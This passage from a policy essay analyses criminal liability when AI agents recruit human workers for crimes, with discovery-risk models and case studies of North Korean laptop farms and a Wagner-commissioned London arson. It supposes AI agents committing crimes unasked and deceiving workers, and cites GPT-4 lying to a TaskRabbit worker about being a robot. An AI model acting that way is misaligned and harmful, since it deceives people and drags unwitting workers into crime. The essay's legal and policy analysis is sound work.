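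The count also makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the eight "no" verdicts are for the AI, which cannot be liable in any scenario. Another is for the unidentified user, but a user who orders a crime is still guilty even if the police never find him. The only two firm "no" verdicts left are in the first row, where an agent breaks the law unasked. Even there, a crime goes entirely unpunished only if every worker was deceived. A crime could also go entirely unpunished in the last row, because a user at the top of a long chain of agents may have intended nothing illegal.

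Wilful blindness may close part of this gap. A commenter on *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated* expects most cases to begin with a vague request, such as increasing the bitcoin in an account, and says the vagueness lets the user deny responsibility. Krook agrees that vague prompts will be the main scenario. But a user who thinks his agent is very probably breaking the law, and avoids reading its messages for that reason, may meet both conditions in *Global-Tech*, though prosecutors would still have to prove what he believed.

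The gap is wider than Krook suggests in one respect. He says that a user who orders one crime is also responsible for a larger one of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is evidence of intent but not a substitute for it. A user who only foresaw that his agent might go further than he asked is therefore harder to convict than he would be under Krook's test.

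### Strict liability for workers and users

Krook proposes strict liability for workers and users where a risk is common knowledge, so they could be responsible without intending harm or being careless. He doesn't work out how this would apply to workers. His section on them argues instead for a duty of care, under which a worker who accepted a suspicious money transfer without checking it would be negligent.

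Strict liability would give workers a reason to ask questions, but they may not get reliable answers. The TaskRabbit worker who asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot received a false answer. The threat of punishment would also make honest work less attractive. Suppose one task in a hundred is dishonest, a worker who does a dishonest task has a 5 per cent chance of being punished, and the penalty is €1,000. The expected penalty is then 50 cents per task. That is small compared with the pay for a long delivery, but far more than the five cents per task that workers earned in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

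The effect on reporting could be worse. In the earlier model, a worker reports a crime when the expected benefit *wH* exceeds his lost pay *Y* plus the trouble *B* that he expects. Suppose he also faces a penalty *F*, with probability *q* if he stays silent and *r* if he reports. He will then report when

wH + (q − r)F > Y + B.

For the worker in the earlier example, reporting was worth €60, but it would mean losing €40 in pay and going through trouble valued at €50. The table adds a €1,000 penalty and made-up probabilities of receiving it.

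| Rule | Chance of penalty if silent | Chance of penalty if he reports | Left side of the formula | Right side | Does he report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance is a defence | 0 | 0 | €60 | €90 | No |
| Strict liability | 5% | 50% | −€390 | €90 | No |
| Strict liability, with immunity for prompt reports | 5% | 0 | €110 | €90 | Yes |
| Ignorance is a defence, and reporting costs only €10 in trouble | 0 | 0 | €60 | €50 | Yes |

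Under strict liability alone, workers who report risk punishment because they have to describe their own offence. Granting immunity to those who report would remove that risk, but the rule would still unjustly punish workers who never noticed anything and so had nothing to report. Making it easier to report also encourages workers who notice something to come forward, without punishing those who don't.

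English judges have long been wary of punishing people who knew nothing. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had been convicted because people smoked cannabis, without her knowledge, in a farmhouse she had let out. The House of Lords quashed her conviction and said courts should presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has made clear that it does not. Parliament could still impose strict liability on gig workers, but I see little case for doing so. A duty of care is fairer because it protects anyone who took reasonable precautions.

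Strict liability suits users better, because a user chooses the agent, sets its spending limit and benefits from its work. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under England's Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers pay for damage without making them criminals. The same approach could compensate an agent's victims without convicting a user who intended no harm. Krook concedes that a test based on known danger would not cover an agent that had never misbehaved. Strict liability might also make an honest user slower to hand over his agent's records, so it would work better if prompt disclosure reduced what he owed.

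Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards, though he recognises that this could also apply to researchers who do so for legitimate reasons. For companies that develop the models, he borrows an Australian approach called systems intentionality, in which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and working practices. A company that released an agent without testing it could then be found reckless even if no single employee was.

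### Duties on platforms and protection for workers

Courts could apply the same reasoning to a labour platform. A marketplace that leaves up postings in which clients openly ask for a hundred accounts with a shared password has a practice of ignoring abuse, whatever its managers say they intended. A platform can fulfil a duty more easily than a worker can, because it sees all of a client's postings.

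Existing duties are narrower. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. That would cover a planned attack but not an ordinary fraud. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general obligation on these companies to monitor everything users post.

UK banks have a stronger financial incentive to detect money mules. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the recipient's bank normally split the cost, so a bank that fails to notice a mule among its customers may have to pay part of the victim's loss. A similar rule for labour platforms would reward good screening without requiring a court to decide what anyone knew.

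Platforms may exclude whole groups of people to protect themselves. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer describes signing up for RentAHuman and learning that its paid jobs were not available in Iran. The lawyer argues that automated compliance checks often block far more than sanctions law requires. Platforms would have less reason to exclude people under a duty to take reasonable precautions, with a right of appeal, than under automatic liability for every crime.

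A platform still depends on workers to report what happens away from its website, and English law already protects some who come forward. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person who began handling money innocently has a defence if he tells the police on his own initiative, as soon as practicable after he first suspects that the money is criminal. Someone who suspected from the start and reports only afterwards needs a reasonable excuse for the delay. These rules encourage early reports, which are the most useful. But they help only people who know about them, and they cover criminal property, not every errand that might serve a crime.

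A broader version could protect any worker who reports a task promptly, before investigators contact him, and keeps his messages. Some knowing accomplices would pretend they had been deceived, but their prompt reports would also give the police an early chance to stop the operation, so the state would lose little by protecting them too. Those who report only after an arrest would have to rely on a leniency programme.

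### Laws and bills in 2026

No law or bill of 2026 appears to deal directly with AI systems that hire people. JURIST's commentary argues that nobody wrote contract or labour law for an employer that is not a legal person, so a worker may not know whom to sue for unpaid wages, let alone who is responsible for a crime.

The closest US proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft on 29 June. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes it as a consumer-protection measure. The Act would let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms and require those agents to act in their users' interests. Its access rules would apply to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, far more than the 776,000 people who had signed up to RentAHuman when JURIST's commentary appeared.

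One provision could still help trace an operation. According to Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers*, providers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The Federal Trade Commission could remove rule-breaking providers from its registry but could not stop platforms from dealing with them, so a criminal could look for a platform that accepted unregistered agents.

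Other bills concern human employers who use AI to manage staff. The federal No Robot Bosses Act would restrict employers from relying mainly on automated systems for important employment decisions, according to Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace*. A California bill with a similar name would stop employers from using automated systems alone to fire or discipline anyone, according to the California Senate's *Lawmakers take targeted approach to regulate AI*. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, a companion to the federal bill, would forbid employers to use workers' data to identify who reported suspected wrongdoing. It would apply to private employers with at least 11 covered workers, so it is unlikely to cover an anonymous client who hires someone for one errand.

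Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, directs the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting the misuse of AI. Forkast's *Who is the defendant when an AI agent acts autonomously* argues that the order assumes a human is using the AI as a tool. That assumption fits most criminal uses so far, but not cases where an agent hires people for a crime its user never requested.

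## Comparing all-knowing, all-deceived and mixed arrangements

An accomplice can inform on an operation at any time, so the risk of exposure from him grows the longer he knows about it. A deceived worker usually does one job and leaves, so the risk from deceived workers grows with the number of hires. Accomplices are therefore the greater risk in a long operation with few tasks, and deceived workers are the greater risk in a short one with many.

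### The chance of discovery

Suppose an operation has *m* accomplices for *T* months, and each has a chance *d* of disclosing it in any one month. If they act independently, the chance of discovery is

1 − (1 − d)^(mT).

Deceived workers with a completion rate of *q* need about *N*/*q* hires to finish *N* tasks. If *a*, *r* and *f* are the chances that a worker notices something wrong, reports it and prompts an investigation, the chance of discovery is

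1 − (1 − arf)^(N/q).

In an example with invented values, an operation has twenty tasks to do in a year. Two accomplices could do all the work, and each has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing the operation in any month, which gives a 21 per cent chance of discovery over the year. Deceived workers, given one task each, would complete only half the tasks, so the operation would need forty workers. If 10 per cent of them notice something, 10 per cent of those report it, and 30 per cent of reports lead to an investigation, the chance of discovery is 11 per cent.

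Deceived workers look about half as dangerous as accomplices on these numbers, but small changes in the assumptions would reverse the result. Accomplices become the safer choice if deceived workers complete fewer than a quarter of their tasks, or if each accomplice's monthly chance of disclosure is below half a per cent. We can't tell from the evidence whether a real operation would meet either condition, because leak rates in the three American scandals discussed earlier differ by a factor of 60 and few studies measure how often deceived workers report anything.

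### When a mix is safer

If the operation uses both groups in full, with two accomplices for the year and forty deceived workers, the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, because the accomplices add their own risk without reducing the workers'. A mix can lower the risk only if the accomplices make enough of those hires unnecessary, for example by checking the work and explaining what went wrong.

With the starting values, one accomplice-month is about as dangerous as 3.3 hires, which is *d* divided by *arf*. Suppose one accomplice supervises the workers and raises their completion rate from 50 to 80 per cent. The operation then needs 25 hires instead of 40. If he does this within three months, he adds as much risk as ten hires but avoids the risk of fifteen, so the total risk falls slightly, to 10 per cent. If he stays for the whole year, it rises to 18 per cent.

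Platforms and police could raise *f* to 1 by investigating every report, or better leniency terms could raise *d* to 3 per cent.

| Arrangement | Starting values | Every report investigated | Better leniency terms | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accomplices for a year | 21% | 21% | 52% | 52% |
| Forty deceived workers | 11% | 33% | 11% | 33% |
| One accomplice for three months, 25 deceived workers | 10% | 25% | 15% | 29% |
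| Two accomplices for a year, forty deceived workers | 30% | 47% | 57% | 68% |

An operation that can choose its helpers will switch to whichever arrangement is safest when conditions change. Before any change, its lowest possible risk is 10 per cent. Better leniency terms raise that only to 11 per cent, because the operation can use only deceived workers instead. Investigating every report raises it to 21 per cent, and the operation is then safest using only accomplices. Making both changes raises it to 29 per cent, more than the sum of their separate effects, because each change makes it harder to avoid the other by switching helpers.

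A real operation does not know these probabilities and would not adjust so precisely. It may also have to deceive its helpers because nobody would knowingly take the job, or tell them the truth because the job makes no sense without an explanation. But regardless of the exact numbers, a policy that deters only one kind of helper gives operations a reason to use the other.

### How much each discovery reveals

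A report about one odd parcel and a full confession count equally toward the chance of discovery, but the confession adds more to exposure, which also counts how much comes to light.

Suppose either accomplice can reveal the whole scheme and each deceived worker can reveal a twentieth of it. The accomplices' exposure is then 0.21, and that of the forty workers is 40 × 0.003 × 0.05, or 0.006. The accomplices' chance of discovery was twice the workers', but their exposure is about 36 times as high.

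Much of that gap disappears if any investigation uncovers half the scheme, as in the earlier example of a platform that reviews all of a client's postings.

| What happens after a worker's report | Exposure from forty deceived workers |
|---|---|
| Investigators pursue 30% of reports and find one worker's part | 0.006 |
| Investigators pursue every report and find one worker's part | 0.02 |
| Investigators pursue 30% of reports and trace half the scheme | 0.06 |
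| Investigators pursue every report and trace half the scheme | 0.17 |

On these numbers, a platform with a small staff would do more damage to an operation by tracing 30 per cent of reports thoroughly than by checking all of them briefly. Brief checks can still be worthwhile if a delay would let someone be harmed.

### Why independence fails

In the formula for deceived workers, each report has an independent chance of leading to an investigation. This is wrong if a platform pools reports, because a second complaint about the same client makes the first more credible.

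Suppose a platform investigates 30 per cent of clients reported once and all clients reported more than once. An operation with forty workers then has a 14 per cent chance of discovery, compared with 11 per cent under the independent formula. The difference is small because an operation of that size will seldom produce two reports. With 200 workers, the chance is 68 per cent rather than 45 per cent, so the independent formula understates the risk much more for the larger operation.

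Workers who receive the same story may also all spot the same flaw in it at once, perhaps because a newspaper has just described the fraud. If all forty workers noticed and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least two reports would be 92 per cent.

The accomplice formula has a similar weakness, because it assumes that *d* is the same every month. An accomplice who has kept quiet for a year may talk within days of an arrest or a quarrel over money. Suppose each of two accomplices has a 0.5 per cent chance of disclosing in each of eleven ordinary months and a 20 per cent chance in one bad month. The chance of discovery over the year is 43 per cent, and most of it comes from the bad month. Survival models can account for risks that change in this way. During the argument over Grimes's model of conspiracies, a reader signing as RichardSJTol wrote that the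 statistician David Cox had published such models with time-varying probabilities in 1972.

### Workers who learn the truth

The formula leaves out workers who notice something and keep quiet, but they may go on working for the operation. Of the forty deceived workers, about four would notice something and at most one would probably report it. If two of those who keep quiet understand what they have found and stay for another six months each, the operation gains twelve unplanned accomplice-months. The chance of discovery then rises from 11 to 21 per cent, as high as with two accomplices from the start.

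Such a worker can also ask to be paid for the risk or for his silence, since he agreed to ordinary pay for what he took to be ordinary work. In the earlier bargaining example, an accomplice who would lose €20,000 if the operation were exposed could demand €20,000 for his silence. A worker who has only just learned the truth has less to lose, because he was innocent until then. If exposure would cost him €4,000, he could demand €28,000.

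Each further job he does adds to what he could be punished for, which lowers the price he can demand. He is therefore freest to leave or report in the first days after he learns the truth, and a clear promise of protection would do the most good then.

### North Korea's remote IT workers

North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to take remote jobs under false or stolen identities, and their wages help pay for its weapons programmes. People, not AI, run this scheme, although Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the workers use AI tools to get hired. Like an AI operation, it needs helpers to do things its organisers cannot do from a distance. The security firm CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), describes the obstacles as physical, financial and legal. For example, when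 an employer posts a laptop to an American address, somebody has to be there to receive it.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her homes from October 2020 to October 2023, according to the indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*. She kept employers' laptops running there so that the companies believed their staff were in the United States. In February 2025 she pleaded guilty to wire-fraud and money-laundering conspiracies and to aggravated identity theft, and she was later sentenced to 102 months in prison. The scheme defrauded 309 US businesses and two international ones, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

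The people who made the scheme possible knew very different amounts about it.

| Participants | What they knew |
|---|---|
| The overseas workers and their managers | That they were using other people's identities to get the jobs |
| Chapman | That the workers were abroad and using false identities, though she denied knowing that a sanctioned country was involved |
| Her assistants | By her account, not that the identities were "borrowed" |
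| Employers | Nothing of the fraud, in general; they thought they had hired people in the United States |

Chapman's denial, which Fortune (2025) reports, would if true make her only partly informed. She knew she was helping with a fraud, but perhaps not which government it served.

She may also have begun as a deceived worker. In March 2020 somebody contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. According to Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025), her lawyers said that she did not understand at first how serious or illegal the work was, and that she continued after she understood because she needed money for her mother's cancer treatment. Her lawyers were asking for a lighter sentence, so they had a motive to say this, but their account matches the path that the FBI describes for many money mules.

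The messages in the indictment leave little doubt about what Chapman knew in the later years. In June 2022 she told one of the workers that she could go to prison if the government flagged her bank account for sending large payments overseas. In March 2023 another worker admitted that the name on a cheque did not belong to a real person, and offered her a 30 per cent fee for help with such cheques. She replied that she could go to prison for fraud, then agreed to try once more. The next cheque was for about $3,800, so the fee would have been about $1,140. That is a lot to pay someone for depositing a cheque, but it makes sense as payment for the risk, though one offer cannot show how her price changed over time.

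Chapman was also careful about what her own helpers knew. In September 2023 a worker asked her to have an identity badge collected from an aerospace company, and she said she would send an assistant. When he confirmed that the identity was not his, she objected that he was asking her to involve the assistant in something illegal. Three weeks later she received $200 in connection with the errand. An operation with one knowing accomplice can therefore acquire deceived workers its organisers never chose, and the accomplice has to keep the secret from them too.

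Deceived workers alone probably could not have replaced Chapman. She dealt with locked laptops at short notice, once half an hour before a worker's team meeting, and made up explanations when employers asked awkward questions. But she also became a hub, as in the network models described earlier. She labelled each laptop with its company and associated identity, and agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. The search revealed much of what she had been doing without her having to inform on anyone.

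### Why the employers did not find her

A scheme may go undiscovered even when it deceives hundreds of employers. If each of the 311 companies had the same 0.3 per cent chance of exposing the scheme as the deceived workers in the invented example, the chance that at least one would do so would be 61 per cent. Most of the companies probably had no reason to look. Heith Janke, who headed the FBI's Phoenix office, explained in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman* that a company checking its logs would see a US internet address, as it expected.

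E-Verify, the US government's online system for checking new employees, had a similar gap. It compares the details on an applicant's documents with federal records, but it could not compare the photograph on a driving licence with the issuing state's copy. A forged licence with a real person's details could therefore pass.

Government agencies did better when they asked for something a person overseas could not easily provide. A supposed contractor for Immigration and Customs Enforcement never submitted the fingerprints the agency required. Another, at the Federal Protective Service, received instructions for a fingerprint appointment, reported a death in the family and resigned. At the General Services Administration, a contractor introduced himself at an online meeting but otherwise could not communicate, and the agency decided to dismiss him within a week.

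These checks protected the agencies, but turning away one worker did not close the laptop farm. All three applicants had given Chapman's address as their home, and two of the agencies were part of the Department of Homeland Security. Comparing addresses would have connected the applicants. Employers also submitted one identity, "Lee Y.", to E-Verify 14 times between September 2021 and November 2022. No single employer could have seen this pattern, though it was not proof of fraud, since a person can change jobs often or hold several.

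The acts listed in the indictment and the official announcement of Chapman's sentence do not include what first led agents to her, such as an employer's report, a bank's records or an informant.

The FBI has since used pooled information. In September 2026 its agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. CrowdStrike, which helped the bureau identify the network, told Volz that it had found an average of two new cases a day that month. A security firm with many clients can recognise a pattern across cases when each client would see only one.

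Federal prosecutors have also charged more of the American helpers. In April 2026, two New Jersey men received sentences of nine years and nearly eight years for a scheme that placed workers at more than 100 companies, according to Help Net Security and the US Department of Justice. Sentences that long give an arrested helper a good reason to bargain. Large parts of an Ohio indictment unsealed in October 2026 concern an American who prosecutors say ran a shell company for the scheme, but they did not charge him. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that the department did not explain why, so the lack of a charge is not enough to count him as an informant.

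North Korea's programme has survived even though it has thousands of workers and the US government described it publicly in May 2022. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but this one no longer depends on keeping its existence secret. Each laptop farm still has to stay secret, though the discovery of one reveals little about the others. For example, the search of Chapman's home exposed most of her part of the scheme but only a small part of the whole programme.

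### Saboteurs who knew only that the job was illegal

On 20 March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that handled aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. According to the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the Wagner Group, a military company that the Russian state had taken under direct control, commissioned the attack online through Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from the Leicester area. Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah invited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena.

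Earl knew the purpose of the attack. Prosecutors accepted that the other four learned it only afterwards. Someone online had told Reeves that the target was a "bad person". Asmena found a driver, whom the jury acquitted of knowing involvement.

The four men fell between deceived workers and fully informed accomplices. They knew they were committing arson, so they could not go to the police without confessing, but they did not know that Wagner was behind it. In the model's terms, each man was unlikely to disclose the plot and could have revealed little about its purpose.

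The arrangement made the operation less reliable. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage, but Earl's contacts thought the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Mensah said that Reeves had offered him £20,000, but the court had no evidence that he received it. The operation left its helpers with a grievance and a reason to keep sending messages, and Mensah and Reeves spent weeks asking Earl for money.

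Reeves learned who was behind the attack and did not report it. He boasted about Wagner to a friend and discussed further attacks with Earl on a Mayfair restaurant and wine shop whose owner had criticised the Russian government. The judge accepted that Reeves may have hoped to trick Earl into paying what Reeves felt he was owed. Mensah was also willing to consider another job once he knew the background. Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from Earl, had part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire and later knew the Mayfair targets. He kept silent even after reading about Earl's arrest, and a jury convicted him of failing to disclose information about terrorism.

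None of the three went to the police, but this is weak evidence of how often people in their position would. Someone who reported such a plot early enough might never be put on trial, so trial records are likely to leave out people who report and understate how often it happens.

### How the police found the arsonists

The fire itself started the investigation, which local officers handled at first, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. Counter-terrorism detectives took over after officers learned of an arson attack on another of the company's warehouses, in Madrid. As with the applicants who shared Chapman's address, the link between two events revealed more than either event alone.

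The detectives arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire. His phone, which held 5,702 instant messages, led them to his Wagner contacts, the men he had recruited and the plan for Mayfair. Security and traffic cameras had also recorded the car, which the driver had registered in his own name, and DNA linked Rose to a knife he had dropped, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*. Mensah had filmed the attack and sent the pictures to Earl as it happened.

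The formulas leave out this route to discovery. If the police have a chance *g* of solving a crime from the scene alone, and *x* is the chance of discovery through helpers, the total is

1 − (1 − g)(1 − x).

If *g* is 50 per cent, the invented operation has a 56 per cent chance of discovery with deceived workers and 61 per cent with accomplices, instead of 11 and 21 per cent. The choice of helpers hardly affects whether the police discover a crime as visible as a warehouse fire. It matters more in a fraud like Chapman's, where the victims may not know for years that they have been defrauded.

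Keeping the purpose from the arsonists did not spare them punishment for it either. Their lawyers argued that a man who did not know about a terrorist purpose should not receive a heavier sentence because of it. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb disagreed, comparing the men to a burglar who steals a locked case without knowing or caring what it holds. His crime is worse if the case contains medicine for a dying patient than if it contains somebody's lunch. She held that the fire had a terrorist connection for all five men, although their ignorance reduced the effect on the sentence. A separate rule, for crimes committed on behalf of a foreign power, applied only to Earl, because it requires that the offender knew or ought to have known about the foreign power.

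The four received between eight and ten years for the arson, including a year on licence. Sentences like these give people a reason to refuse an illegal job whose purpose nobody will explain. They may have less effect on someone who has already done such a job, because if he learns its purpose, he will also learn that his crime was more serious than he thought.

The investigation did not reach the people who had ordered the attack. The judge said that no Russian national had been at risk of discovery or capture. Earl was the best-informed person within reach of the police, and he knew his contacts as "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike". His arrest still stopped the attacks on two businesses in Mayfair, both of which had people living above them. Evans could have warned the police about those attacks at least ten days earlier.
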